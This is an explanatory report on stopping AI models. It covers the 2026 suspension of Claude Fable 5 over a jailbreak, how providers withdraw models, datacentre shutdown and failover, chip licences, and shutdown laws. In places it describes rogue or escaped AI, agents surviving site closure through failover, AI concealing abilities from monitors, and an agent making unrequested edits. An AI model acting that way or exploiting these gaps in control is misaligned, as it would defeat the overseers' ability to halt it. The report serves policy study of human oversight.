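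Anthropic has an interest in these results, and it showed Moussouris the report. But Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding that would contradict them. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

A jailbreak can matter even when its first demonstration is harmless, because the same technique might get the model to do something worse. Officials could not rule that out in a day. That uncertainty justifies a short stop while someone checks. Even thezvi, who considers the evidence against Fable 5 nonsense, thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards. The same uncertainty is a much weaker justification for a stop that lasted almost three weeks.

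### How a provider withdraws a model

Customers' programs request a model by name, so the provider can withdraw it by refusing requests for that name. Willison's script got error 404, the standard code for "not found".

If the hypothetical provider did this, one change to its API service would make all 400,000 sessions fail at their next request. The 2,000 replicas would still be loaded and running, but idle. The provider would soon need their chips because many customers would follow the advice in the error message and switch to its older model. Engineers would have to load the older model's weights onto those chips, or that model could become overloaded.

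The provider also has to close the routes that run through other companies. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had launched Fable 5 through both its own Bedrock service and a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Google Cloud and Microsoft sold access too. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June and kept the other Claude models. Not every reseller further down the chain has to cooperate. The error that APIYI's customers received came from Bedrock, so the model would have stopped for them even if APIYI had done nothing.

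Providers usually withdraw models slowly. On 31 July, GitHub gave a month's notice that it would drop several older models from Copilot, named a replacement for each, and let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of them. AWS had promised in its product documentation page *Claude Fable 5* that the model would stay available until at least 9 June 2027, but customers who planned around that date got no notice of its withdrawal.

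None of these steps deletes the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It made the promise with ordinary retirements in mind, such as Claude Opus 3's in January 2026, but keeping the weights also means that Anthropic can reverse an emergency withdrawal.

Deletion would be slower and harder to verify than withdrawal. Someone would have to find the copies on replicas, in backups, in training checkpoints and on cloud companies' machines. OpenAI took six days to find the last running copy of a model that had never left the company. Deleting the weights would also prevent investigators from reproducing the fault. But deletion would remove two risks that remain after a withdrawal, which are that someone steals the weights and that the company puts the model back too soon.

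### What outlived the withdrawal

The June withdrawal left an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in use. Anthropic had given it to roughly 200 organisations before releasing Mythos 5, and some of them kept it. The industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join the programme.

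The order's wording partly explains the confusion. Lutnick's letter named "the Mythos or Fable models" without a version number, which could easily include Mythos Preview, but Techzine reports that the order did not explicitly mention the preview. Anthropic never published its criteria for deciding who kept access. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so if the danger was a model that is very good at hacking, the order left one running at organisations Anthropic trusted.

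Internal copies can also stay in use after a model is withdrawn. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American employees, from using the models. Anthropic and government researchers spent part of the suspension testing Fable 5's safeguards, which presumably required running the model. An order to stop every copy would have made it harder to find out whether the model was safe to bring back.

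Whether fine-tuned versions keep working depends on how the customer made them. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small extra file, which is useless without the original. If the provider withdraws the original from its servers, these versions stop working too. Other methods produce a complete new set of weights with its own name, and the provider has to find and withdraw each one. The provider cannot withdraw models that other companies have trained on its model's answers, as Anthropic accuses three Chinese firms of doing with Claude.

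The agent programs are the parts that can most easily keep working after the model is withdrawn. The invoice-paying agent, for example, could have switched to a backup model and kept running. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for aliases (general names such as "latest" that point to the current model), routing rules and backup settings that may still lead to a withdrawn model.

A substitute may also behave differently. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner advises company executives not to rely on automatic switching. It recommends pausing any work that cannot tolerate lower quality, changed safety behaviour or a different way of using tools. For an agent that pays bills, that probably means having a person approve the first payments after a change of model.

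Switching to an older model also helps only if the older model lacks the fault. In June the older model had the same fault, at least for the behaviour in Amazon's report. The error message directed people to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Officials may have been worried about what else Fable 5 could do, and Opus 4.8 was less capable at hacking overall, but the withdrawal did not remove anyone's access to the demonstrated ability.

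Older versions also become scarcer as hosts retire them. GitHub announced in September that it would drop Claude Opus 4.7 from Copilot on 2 October, and recommended the newer Opus 5. Amazon still listed Opus 4.7 a few days after that date. A customer who needs to go back to an older model may therefore find it at one host but not another.

### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government had taken a whole model offline over a fault in the software around it, and all the repairs Anthropic describes were to those safeguards.

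Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public version, but it also had few users, and Anthropic knew who they were. The public version could not return until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

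Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible, and a developer had it working on Bedrock the same day (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Perez points out that the return was staged and depended on evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI barely cover how a model should come back.

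Restoring the model did not necessarily return customers' software to it. Cosmic, which sells tools for managing website content, had moved some customers' agents to Opus 4.8 during the suspension. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Cosmic told those customers that their agents would stay on Opus 4.8 unless they switched them back.

### Who was cut off

Axios reported on 27 June that when the model disappeared, developers found automated work stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. How much work they lost is unclear. Gartner judged that the immediate effect on organisations was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The same order against a model that companies had built on for a year would have done far more damage.

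The order also affected people it was meant to protect. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency, the US government's electronic intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5, though they may have been able to use earlier versions. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories were AI customers and suppliers with their own interests to protect, but many of them did use these models to find and repair flaws.

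According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered the safeguards at launch. At that rate, fewer than 20,000 of the hypothetical provider's 400,000 sessions would trigger them, and withdrawing the model would interrupt more than 380,000 others. The 5% figure is a poor measure of misuse because it includes many harmless requests, which Anthropic's deliberately overcautious classifiers blocked, and misses any jailbreaks that got past them. Still, it is hard to imagine that more than a small minority of Fable 5's users were trying to hack anything.

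In some emergencies, cutting off this many people would be reasonable. For example, attackers might already be using a published jailbreak against hospitals, and a new classifier to block it might take days. An official can order the model's withdrawal in one sentence, without an investigation or a list of accounts.

The June case was less urgent. Nobody had reported an attack, the technique was narrow, and Anthropic's classifiers could already divert individual requests to a weaker model. Perhaps Anthropic could have diverted every request about software security that weekend and kept Fable 5 available for other requests. That would have annoyed many programmers but disrupted far less than a complete withdrawal. Public accounts of the talks mention only demands to pull or pause the model.

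### Models that nobody can withdraw

The June order worked because Anthropic had not published the model's weights. If it had, it could still have closed its own service and asked the cloud companies to close theirs, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept running the model. The new classifier would not have helped either, because it runs alongside the model on Anthropic's servers, and people running their own copies could leave it out.

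While Fable 5 was offline, anyone determined to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report could have used an open model instead. One of the models that reproduced the report's findings was Kimi K2.7, from a family of models that the Chinese company Moonshot has released with open weights. TechSpot cites security experts who made the same point about open Chinese models, which US export controls do not cover.

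Such models have also been included in ordinary American products. GitHub Copilot, for example, offered Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from the same family, alongside models from Anthropic and Google.

The companies between the developer and the user can still do a good deal:

- A site that distributes weights can take down the download page, which slows new users but leaves existing copies alone.
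- A company that runs the model for others can stop. GitHub's September notice also dropped Kimi K2.7 Code from Copilot. This was routine housekeeping, with the newer Kimi K3 as the suggested replacement, but GitHub could do the same in an emergency.
- A cloud company can ban the model in its terms and close the accounts of customers who run it. It would first have to find them, which is difficult when customers rent bare machines and load their own software.
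- A company that has built the model into its product can replace it. Only that company can do this safely, because it has to check that the product still works.

If the largest hosts and cloud companies acted together, they could probably remove an open model from most commercial products within weeks. They could not stop a group with its own hardware from running it. The outside team that ran DeepSeek's published model needed 12 machines, which a criminal gang might struggle to assemble but a government or a large company would not.

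The June withdrawal may have made this problem slightly worse. Alex Stamos, a security executive who wrote a letter protesting the order, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US firms and setting up open-weight models on alternative hardware, as thezvi recounts. Those companies wanted protection from another sudden order. If one of the open models they chose turns out to be dangerous, the government will have to persuade each of them to switch it off.

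## What happens when a datacentre is shut down?

Shutting down a datacentre is probably the closest thing in AI to an emergency stop. Nobody can recall published weights, but anyone who runs them needs chips and electricity, and a datacentre supplies both at a location that officials can visit. Some machine rooms have a red button near the exit that cuts the power.

Staff can disconnect a site from the network, shut down its machines in sequence, or cut the power. The times below are rough and vary a good deal between sites.

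| Method | Typical time | What it destroys | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the network | Seconds to minutes | Nothing on the machines, though exchanges with the outside break off | The site's operator, its network suppliers, or a tenant for its own machines |
| Stopping machines in order | Minutes to hours | Very little, if programs save their work first | Whoever runs the software, often a tenant |
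| Cutting the power | Seconds from inside the building, a day or more from outside | Anything held only in memory, and possibly half-written files | The building's operator; the electricity company controls only the outside supply |

Facebook disconnected all its datacentres by accident on 4 October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command took down the network that linked them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The machines were still running, but the outage had also broken the tools engineers would have used to reach them. Facebook later said it had sent staff to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down.

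Disconnecting a datacentre that runs a dangerous model from outside networks would block the model's next action in the outside world and preserve the evidence. However, the model could keep working inside the datacentre, and the people in charge might lock themselves out.

An orderly stop avoids most of the damage. The load balancer stops sending new requests to the site, replicas finish their answers, programs write their logs, and the machines shut down. Even an orderly stop can go wrong. When cooling failed at a Google site in London during the heatwave of July 2022, engineers powered down part of the site to protect the equipment. They also tried to route Google's internal services away from the overheated zone, but mistakenly routed them away from all three London zones.

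Cutting the outside electricity supply hardly works as an emergency measure. Batteries take over at once, diesel generators start within seconds, and the fuel on site often lasts a day or two. Somebody inside the datacentre also has to switch off the backup supply. According to the local fire service's report, that took about three hours during the 2021 fire at the French cloud company OVH's Strasbourg site, because the building had no single cut-off.

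The weights survive all three methods, since they are also stored on disk. Anyone who restores the power and the network can load them again.

### Why the service carries on

Providers spread a service over several sites so that a fire or flood at one does not stop the service. Load balancers check every few seconds whether each site is responding. If a site fails several checks in a row, they send its traffic elsewhere. Open sessions then continue at another site, much as they do when a single replica fails. This happens automatically, whether the site went down because of a fire or a government order.

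If the hypothetical provider loses one of its five sites, its 400,000 sessions have to share the remaining 1,600 replicas, so each replica would have to serve 250 sessions instead of 200. Suppose a replica can handle at most 240. Then 1,600 × 240 = 384,000 sessions continue, and the provider drops the other 16,000, or 4%.

| Sites closed | Replicas left | Sessions that continue | Sessions dropped |
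|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 384,000 | 16,000 (4%) |
| 2 | 1,200 | 288,000 | 112,000 (28%) |
| 3 | 800 | 192,000 | 208,000 (52%) |
| 4 | 400 | 96,000 | 304,000 (76%) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 400,000 (100%) |

The load balancer drops sessions based on load, and a dangerous session puts no more load on a replica than a harmless one. Suppose the agent that officials want to stop was running at the closed site. The other four sites had 320,000 sessions and room for 64,000 more, so they can take 64,000 of the closed site's 80,000 sessions. If no sessions already running at those four sites are dropped, the agent has a four in five chance of continuing. If ten copies of it were running at the closed site, the chance that all ten are dropped is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

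Even a dropped agent may come back, because its program keeps retrying and places open up as other sessions end.

The provider could prevent this by configuring its load balancers not to move the work, or by withdrawing the model from every site. Both require the provider's cooperation, which would make closing the datacentre largely unnecessary. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial industry, makes a fair exception for work concentrated at sites in one country. For example, some customers insist that their data stay in Britain, so if every British site closed, their sessions could not move elsewhere.

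### What else depends on the site

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cluster of datacentres in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the website of the UK tax authority. According to Amazon's account, two automated programs that maintain internet address records interfered with each other and left the record for one database service empty, so other software could not find the database. This happened without anyone switching off a building. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers for about another eleven hours.

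The outage affected a whole region, so it is imperfect evidence about shutting down a single site. Closing one building would probably affect less, since Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power. But the outage does show that a building's location is a poor guide to who depends on it. Many of the affected services had customers thousands of miles away, and some had machines in other regions that still relied on Virginia for a particular function.

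Those hidden links also mean that failover does not always work. A dangerous agent might stop because its program happened to need something at the closed site. The people ordering the shutdown could not rely on this, because they would rarely know about the link in advance.

Governments may not know how a shutdown would affect their own departments. In a Commons debate on 16 June 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology select committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Onwurah had spent seven years asking how much the British government depends on the two companies, and found that nobody tracks it across departments, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister who ordered an Amazon site to close could therefore cut off another department without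 knowing it.

A-Team Insight points out that in finance, trading systems, settlement and compliance archives can share infrastructure with the work that officials want to stop. Stopping only the dangerous work is more proportionate but harder, because somebody has to know which machines it runs on. Without that knowledge, officials must either leave it running or shut down everything in the datacentre. Some of the racks that serve ChatGPT are in Google's datacentres, so an order aimed at OpenAI could also disrupt Google's customers.

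### Britain's last-resort power

The June debate was about a cyber security bill, and some MPs wanted the bill to include a power to close datacentres. Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported the proposal, along with Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), sponsored by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of datacentres, or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre".

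The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" covers large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Companies could go to the High Court if officials closed their premises or turned off their systems to enforce the rules, and the court could order compensation.

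Much of the clause is about preparation. Datacentre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the minister, hold regular drills, and complete an incident report and repairs before reopening. These duties seem more useful than the power to give the order. For example, the fire in Strasbourg would have been easier to fight if someone had checked beforehand how to turn off the electricity.

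But the definitions leave gaps. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face was available to neither, so the clause would probably not have covered it even if OpenAI had been running it in Britain.

The bill also leaves a gap for small sites, because it regulates most datacentres only if they have at least one megawatt of computing equipment. An outside team ran DeepSeek's published model on 12 machines, which would draw roughly an eighth of that. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in February that smaller sites could still come under the bill if they supply essential services (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). That provision is unlikely to cover a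 criminal gang with a rack of chips.

The Commons never voted on the clause. On 16 June it voted on three other amendments, rejected them all, and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Members of the House of Lords took up the idea again in September and called it a "vital safety net", according to Fadilpašić's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026).

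The government rejected Sobel's clause on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). That is true of AI as a whole, but the clause was about particular datacentres and systems, and a minister can have a datacentre in Britain switched off.

The bill would also let ministers order a regulated company to take any action that is necessary and proportionate for national security in response to a threat, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). As worded, that could include turning machines off. If so, the government lost the drills and the secure line, more than the legal authority, when the clause was rejected.

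The government has a stronger case about sites abroad. If one of the hypothetical provider's five sites were in Britain, closing it would leave 96% of sessions running, and British users would get their answers from the other four. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a similar objection from the head of a British cloud company, who wants Britain to rely less on foreign technology.

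On 19 October the government tabled an amendment of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to come later. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would also give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspectors could find out where a model runs, which a minister would need to know before ordering a shutdown.

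### Switches inside the chips

A control built into the chip would work in any country and in any building. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discuss operating licences for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A secure part of the chip would check for a licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The licence would expire after a set time, and without a new one the chip would stop or slow down. The issuer could decline to renew the licence instead of sending a stop command.

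How fast this works depends on how long a licence lasts. Suppose the hypothetical provider's chips have 30-day licences, all the chips in a replica renew together, and the replicas' renewal dates are spread evenly over the 30 days. If the regulator stops renewing, the provider loses 2,000 ÷ 30, or about 67 replicas a day. It needs 400,000 ÷ 240, or about 1,667 replicas, to carry every session, so failover would keep every session running for the first five days. One-hour licences would stop the chips fast enough for an emergency, but an hour-long fault at the licensing office could then stop chips all over the world.

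The owner of a chip may also try to disable the check. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many circuits instead of one. Each block verifies the signature on a licence. It also issues a random number that the licence has to match, which stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The blocks use standard circuit components, so existing factories could make them.

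Neither idea had got far by late 2026. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) gave hardware-enabled controls its lowest grade for readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes existed. In August 2025, NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in its chips, arguing that they would help hackers. For chips, Perez's 2026 list of stopping points includes only export controls on new purchases. Manufacturers cannot add a circuit to a chip that is already in a rack, so even if they changed their designs tomorrow, existing chips would run without it for years.

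A chip licence also applies regardless of what the chip is doing. If several customers share a group of chips, a lapsed licence stops all their work, much as closing the datacentre would.

### Is a datacentre the easy case?

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. In their paper's appendix on emergencies, they write that shutting down a dangerous AI is "relatively technically straightforward" if it is confined to datacentres. If it has spread widely over personal computers, they are not sure that anyone could shut it down.

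The first half of this is right about the technology. The paper gives datacentre-level controls its highest grade for readiness, meaning that no technical hurdle remains, and nothing in the outages above contradicts that. But because of failover, officials have to close, at about the same time, every site that can run the model. That means five buildings for the hypothetical provider, and for Anthropic it would mean going through several companies.

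They also need a complete list of sites. Barnett and colleagues strongly emphasise this and recommend that governments start tracking chips internationally soon, because tracking will only get harder. In July, OpenAI spent six days searching for the last running copy of its own model, which supports their argument.

Sites abroad are more a political obstacle than a technical one. The paper mostly assumes that governments will act together, which would remove the obstacle if it happened. When other tenants share a building, shutting it down is more damaging but no harder to carry out, though the damage could easily make a minister hesitate for hours. "Straightforward" therefore describes a shutdown in which one authority knows all the sites, controls them, and accepts the damage. That description nearly fits a laboratory stopping its own unreleased model, but not a government facing a commercial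 service.

The effect of shutting down a datacentre depends on what has spread beyond it. One replica of a leading model can fill a rack of 72 GPUs, so such a model could not simply move onto people's laptops. Its agent programs could, but they would still depend on a model in some datacentre. Smaller models with open weights do run on personal computers, and a network of hijacked machines might run something larger, slowly. Barnett and colleagues describe this as the pessimistic scenario and say that tracking down all the copies could be effectively impossible.

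The paper suggests slowing an AI's spread beforehand. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check that a new customer is a real person, which would make it harder for an AI to rent machines or earn money. Companies could find and repair security flaws before an AI exploits them. The paper also recommends circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, to keep the failures an AI causes from cascading if nobody can stop it.

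### Measures of last resort

If an AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider doing far more than shutting down datacentres. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electricity grid, using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and using aggressive cyber weapons, but only as subjects for research.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, examines three measures that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool AI" built to fight the rogue AI. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none of them is reliable, and each carries great uncertainty and the risk of catastrophic side effects.

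A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a vast area. The pulse would hit hospitals and water pumps as well as AI chips, and might not damage well-shielded machines. The internet has no central switch. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose operators would have to coordinate a shutdown, probably over the internet. Even if they succeeded, an AI inside a datacentre could keep running, as Facebook's machines did during its 2021 outage. A tool AI deployed to stop another AI would itself be a powerful system that spreads across other people's computers, and somebody might later have to stop it too.

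A developer can withdraw a model that runs in several datacentres without shutting down large parts of the internet. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within an evening. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The article suggests that killing a rogue AI might mean killing large parts of the internet, since models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several datacentres. That may be true of an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

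A government would also need to know whose AI it was facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. In the first days after the attack on Hugging Face, a government able to shut down any datacentre in the world would not have known which one to close.

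## What do laws and company policies say must be stopped?

Few AI laws would let a government close a datacentre, even if it knew which one to close. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies, and only seven have a binding stop provision. Perez defines a stop provision as one that lets an authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires someone to build in the means to halt a system. No text in force covers the servers that run an AI deployment, the chips in them or the power supply.

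The seven laws and regulations are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU's law, Vietnam's and the older South Korean one provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. California's law, for example, requires a supplier to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out that the customer has altered the AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for everyone else.

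The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates what the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem. Counting them as one law makes the figure seven out of 28. The survey also covers only texts written mainly to govern AI, so it omits general powers over exports, electricity or national security. The June order against Anthropic used one of these general powers.

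| Text | What has to stop | Who can order or start the stop | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | The person the deployer assigns to oversee it | That person's judgement | Adopted, but does not apply yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | The European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | Usable since 2 August 2026 |
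| South Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The technology's operation and the services it provides to others | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam, Article 12 of the Law on Artificial Intelligence | An AI system | Its developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
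| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI services | A service | Its provider, or regulators | A major security threat, or a provider's refusal to correct violations | In force since July 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | An "artificial intelligence system", or access to it | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" outside testing | In a House committee |

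Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete national law. It obliges developers and providers to act after a serious incident, and the state agency can also require a suspension without waiting for them to fail.

### Europe's stop button and its recall power

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and education, to let a human overseer interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The overseer works for the deployer, and no public authority can order that person to press the button. If one employer stopped its hiring software this way, others could keep using the same software. The invoice-paying agent would probably not count as high-risk, so nobody would have to give it a stop button.

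An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under it, the European Commission can ask a provider to limit a model's availability in the EU, take it off the market or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

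The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes this as the authority that American lawmakers are still trying to create. Perez writes that no public authority in the EU may use the operational stop, but he is referring to the button on high-risk systems, so the two accounts are compatible. He counts Article 93 separately, as a power over the market and the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model.

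The Act is less clear about what "recall" means for a model. Its definition, written for AI systems, includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. If the same meaning applies to models, the Commission could require a provider to disable a model that European companies are already using. This question may matter little in practice for a model that runs only on the provider's servers, because the provider can withdraw it from Europe by refusing European customers' requests while its replicas keep serving everyone else.

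The Act is harder to apply to a model that has never been on the market. OpenAI did not release the research model behind most of the July attack, so the Commission could not have withdrawn it from the market. According to The Next Web, it is unsettled whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents covered that model. It is also unknown whether the Commission has ever used Article 93, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it.

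### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea's provision dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. It lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The request can go to a developer, a service provider or a business that uses the technology, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

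However, the law only lets the science minister *recommend* that companies build a shutdown function. A company without one could presumably give that as its good cause. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated organisation, could handle a real emergency. The trigger is also too narrow to cover a fraudulent payment, and probably too narrow to cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

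Korea's newer AI law took effect in January 2026. It lets the science minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

Perez's analysis of past AI incidents suggests that the lack of a duty to build a shutdown function is a serious gap. In 632 of the 1,213 incidents he analysed, a stop was possible but absent. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in the other 126. But for systems that acted with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This sample is small, and only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, while most of the others involved vehicles or robots. Still, the results suggest that a power to order a stop may achieve little with agents unless someone is also required to build the means of stopping them.

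### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to "promptly" carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

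This definition would have suited OpenAI's situation in July 2026 well, if the research model was large enough to count. It applies whether or not a model has been released, and it includes the training runs in which agents first used the software store to communicate. It also includes derivatives, so a duty to be able to stop each one promptly would have given OpenAI a reason to keep a complete list of its checkpoints. The definition would not have covered the agents' message boards or the accounts they had created.

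In California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, the words "controlled by the developer" sensibly exclude weights that other people have downloaded. In some circumstances, the bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down. No law in force comes as close to requiring shutdown at the datacentre level, though Britain's rejected datacentre amendment would have gone further.

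The PAUSE Act of 2026, another bill that California did not enact, would have stopped something much smaller. If a user credibly expressed a personal crisis twice within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have had to stay silent until a human moderator reviewed the exchange.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

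The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to require covered companies to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
2. Terminate users' access.
3. Suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky.
4. Shut the technology down.

The bill is therefore more flexible than its title suggests, and the third ability would let a company act against a single fraudster without affecting other customers. But the bill does not explain how shutting a technology down differs from stopping its inference. A provider that refuses every request for a model has stopped inference. Shutting down could mean the same thing, or it could mean removing the weights from the idle replicas or switching off the machines.

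The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system's output, cutting its computing power, disabling one ability, or moving work that depends on it to an earlier version. An earlier version may have the same fault, as Anthropic found in June.

#### Who is covered

The bill applies only to large companies. It covers a company only if developing the technology took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

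The revenue test could accidentally exempt the newest models. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 at any time in 2026. This gap would not arise if the phrase means all of a company's qualifying models together. The Secretary could settle the meaning, because the bill calls for updated definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

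#### What triggers an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- The technology does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The technology conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
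- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The threshold for harm is high, and the Secretary could not issue an order just because ten deaths seemed likely. The loss-of-control category, by contrast, has no minimum harm. When Google's coding agent made edits that a user in Yan's study had not requested, it was arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Read literally, the bill would require Google to report those edits within 15 days of learning about them. An order has to be proportionate, so a sensible Secretary would not shut down Gemini over a few unwanted edits. But thousands of such reports could make a serious one easy to miss.

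#### What happens after an order

A company under an order would have to notify operators and users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify by audit or inspection. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system automatically produces about its own operation). Perez found no other American proposal that requires this. That duty applies only to the company under the order, so if the provider of the invoice agent's model received one, the firm using the agent could still delete the agent's log.

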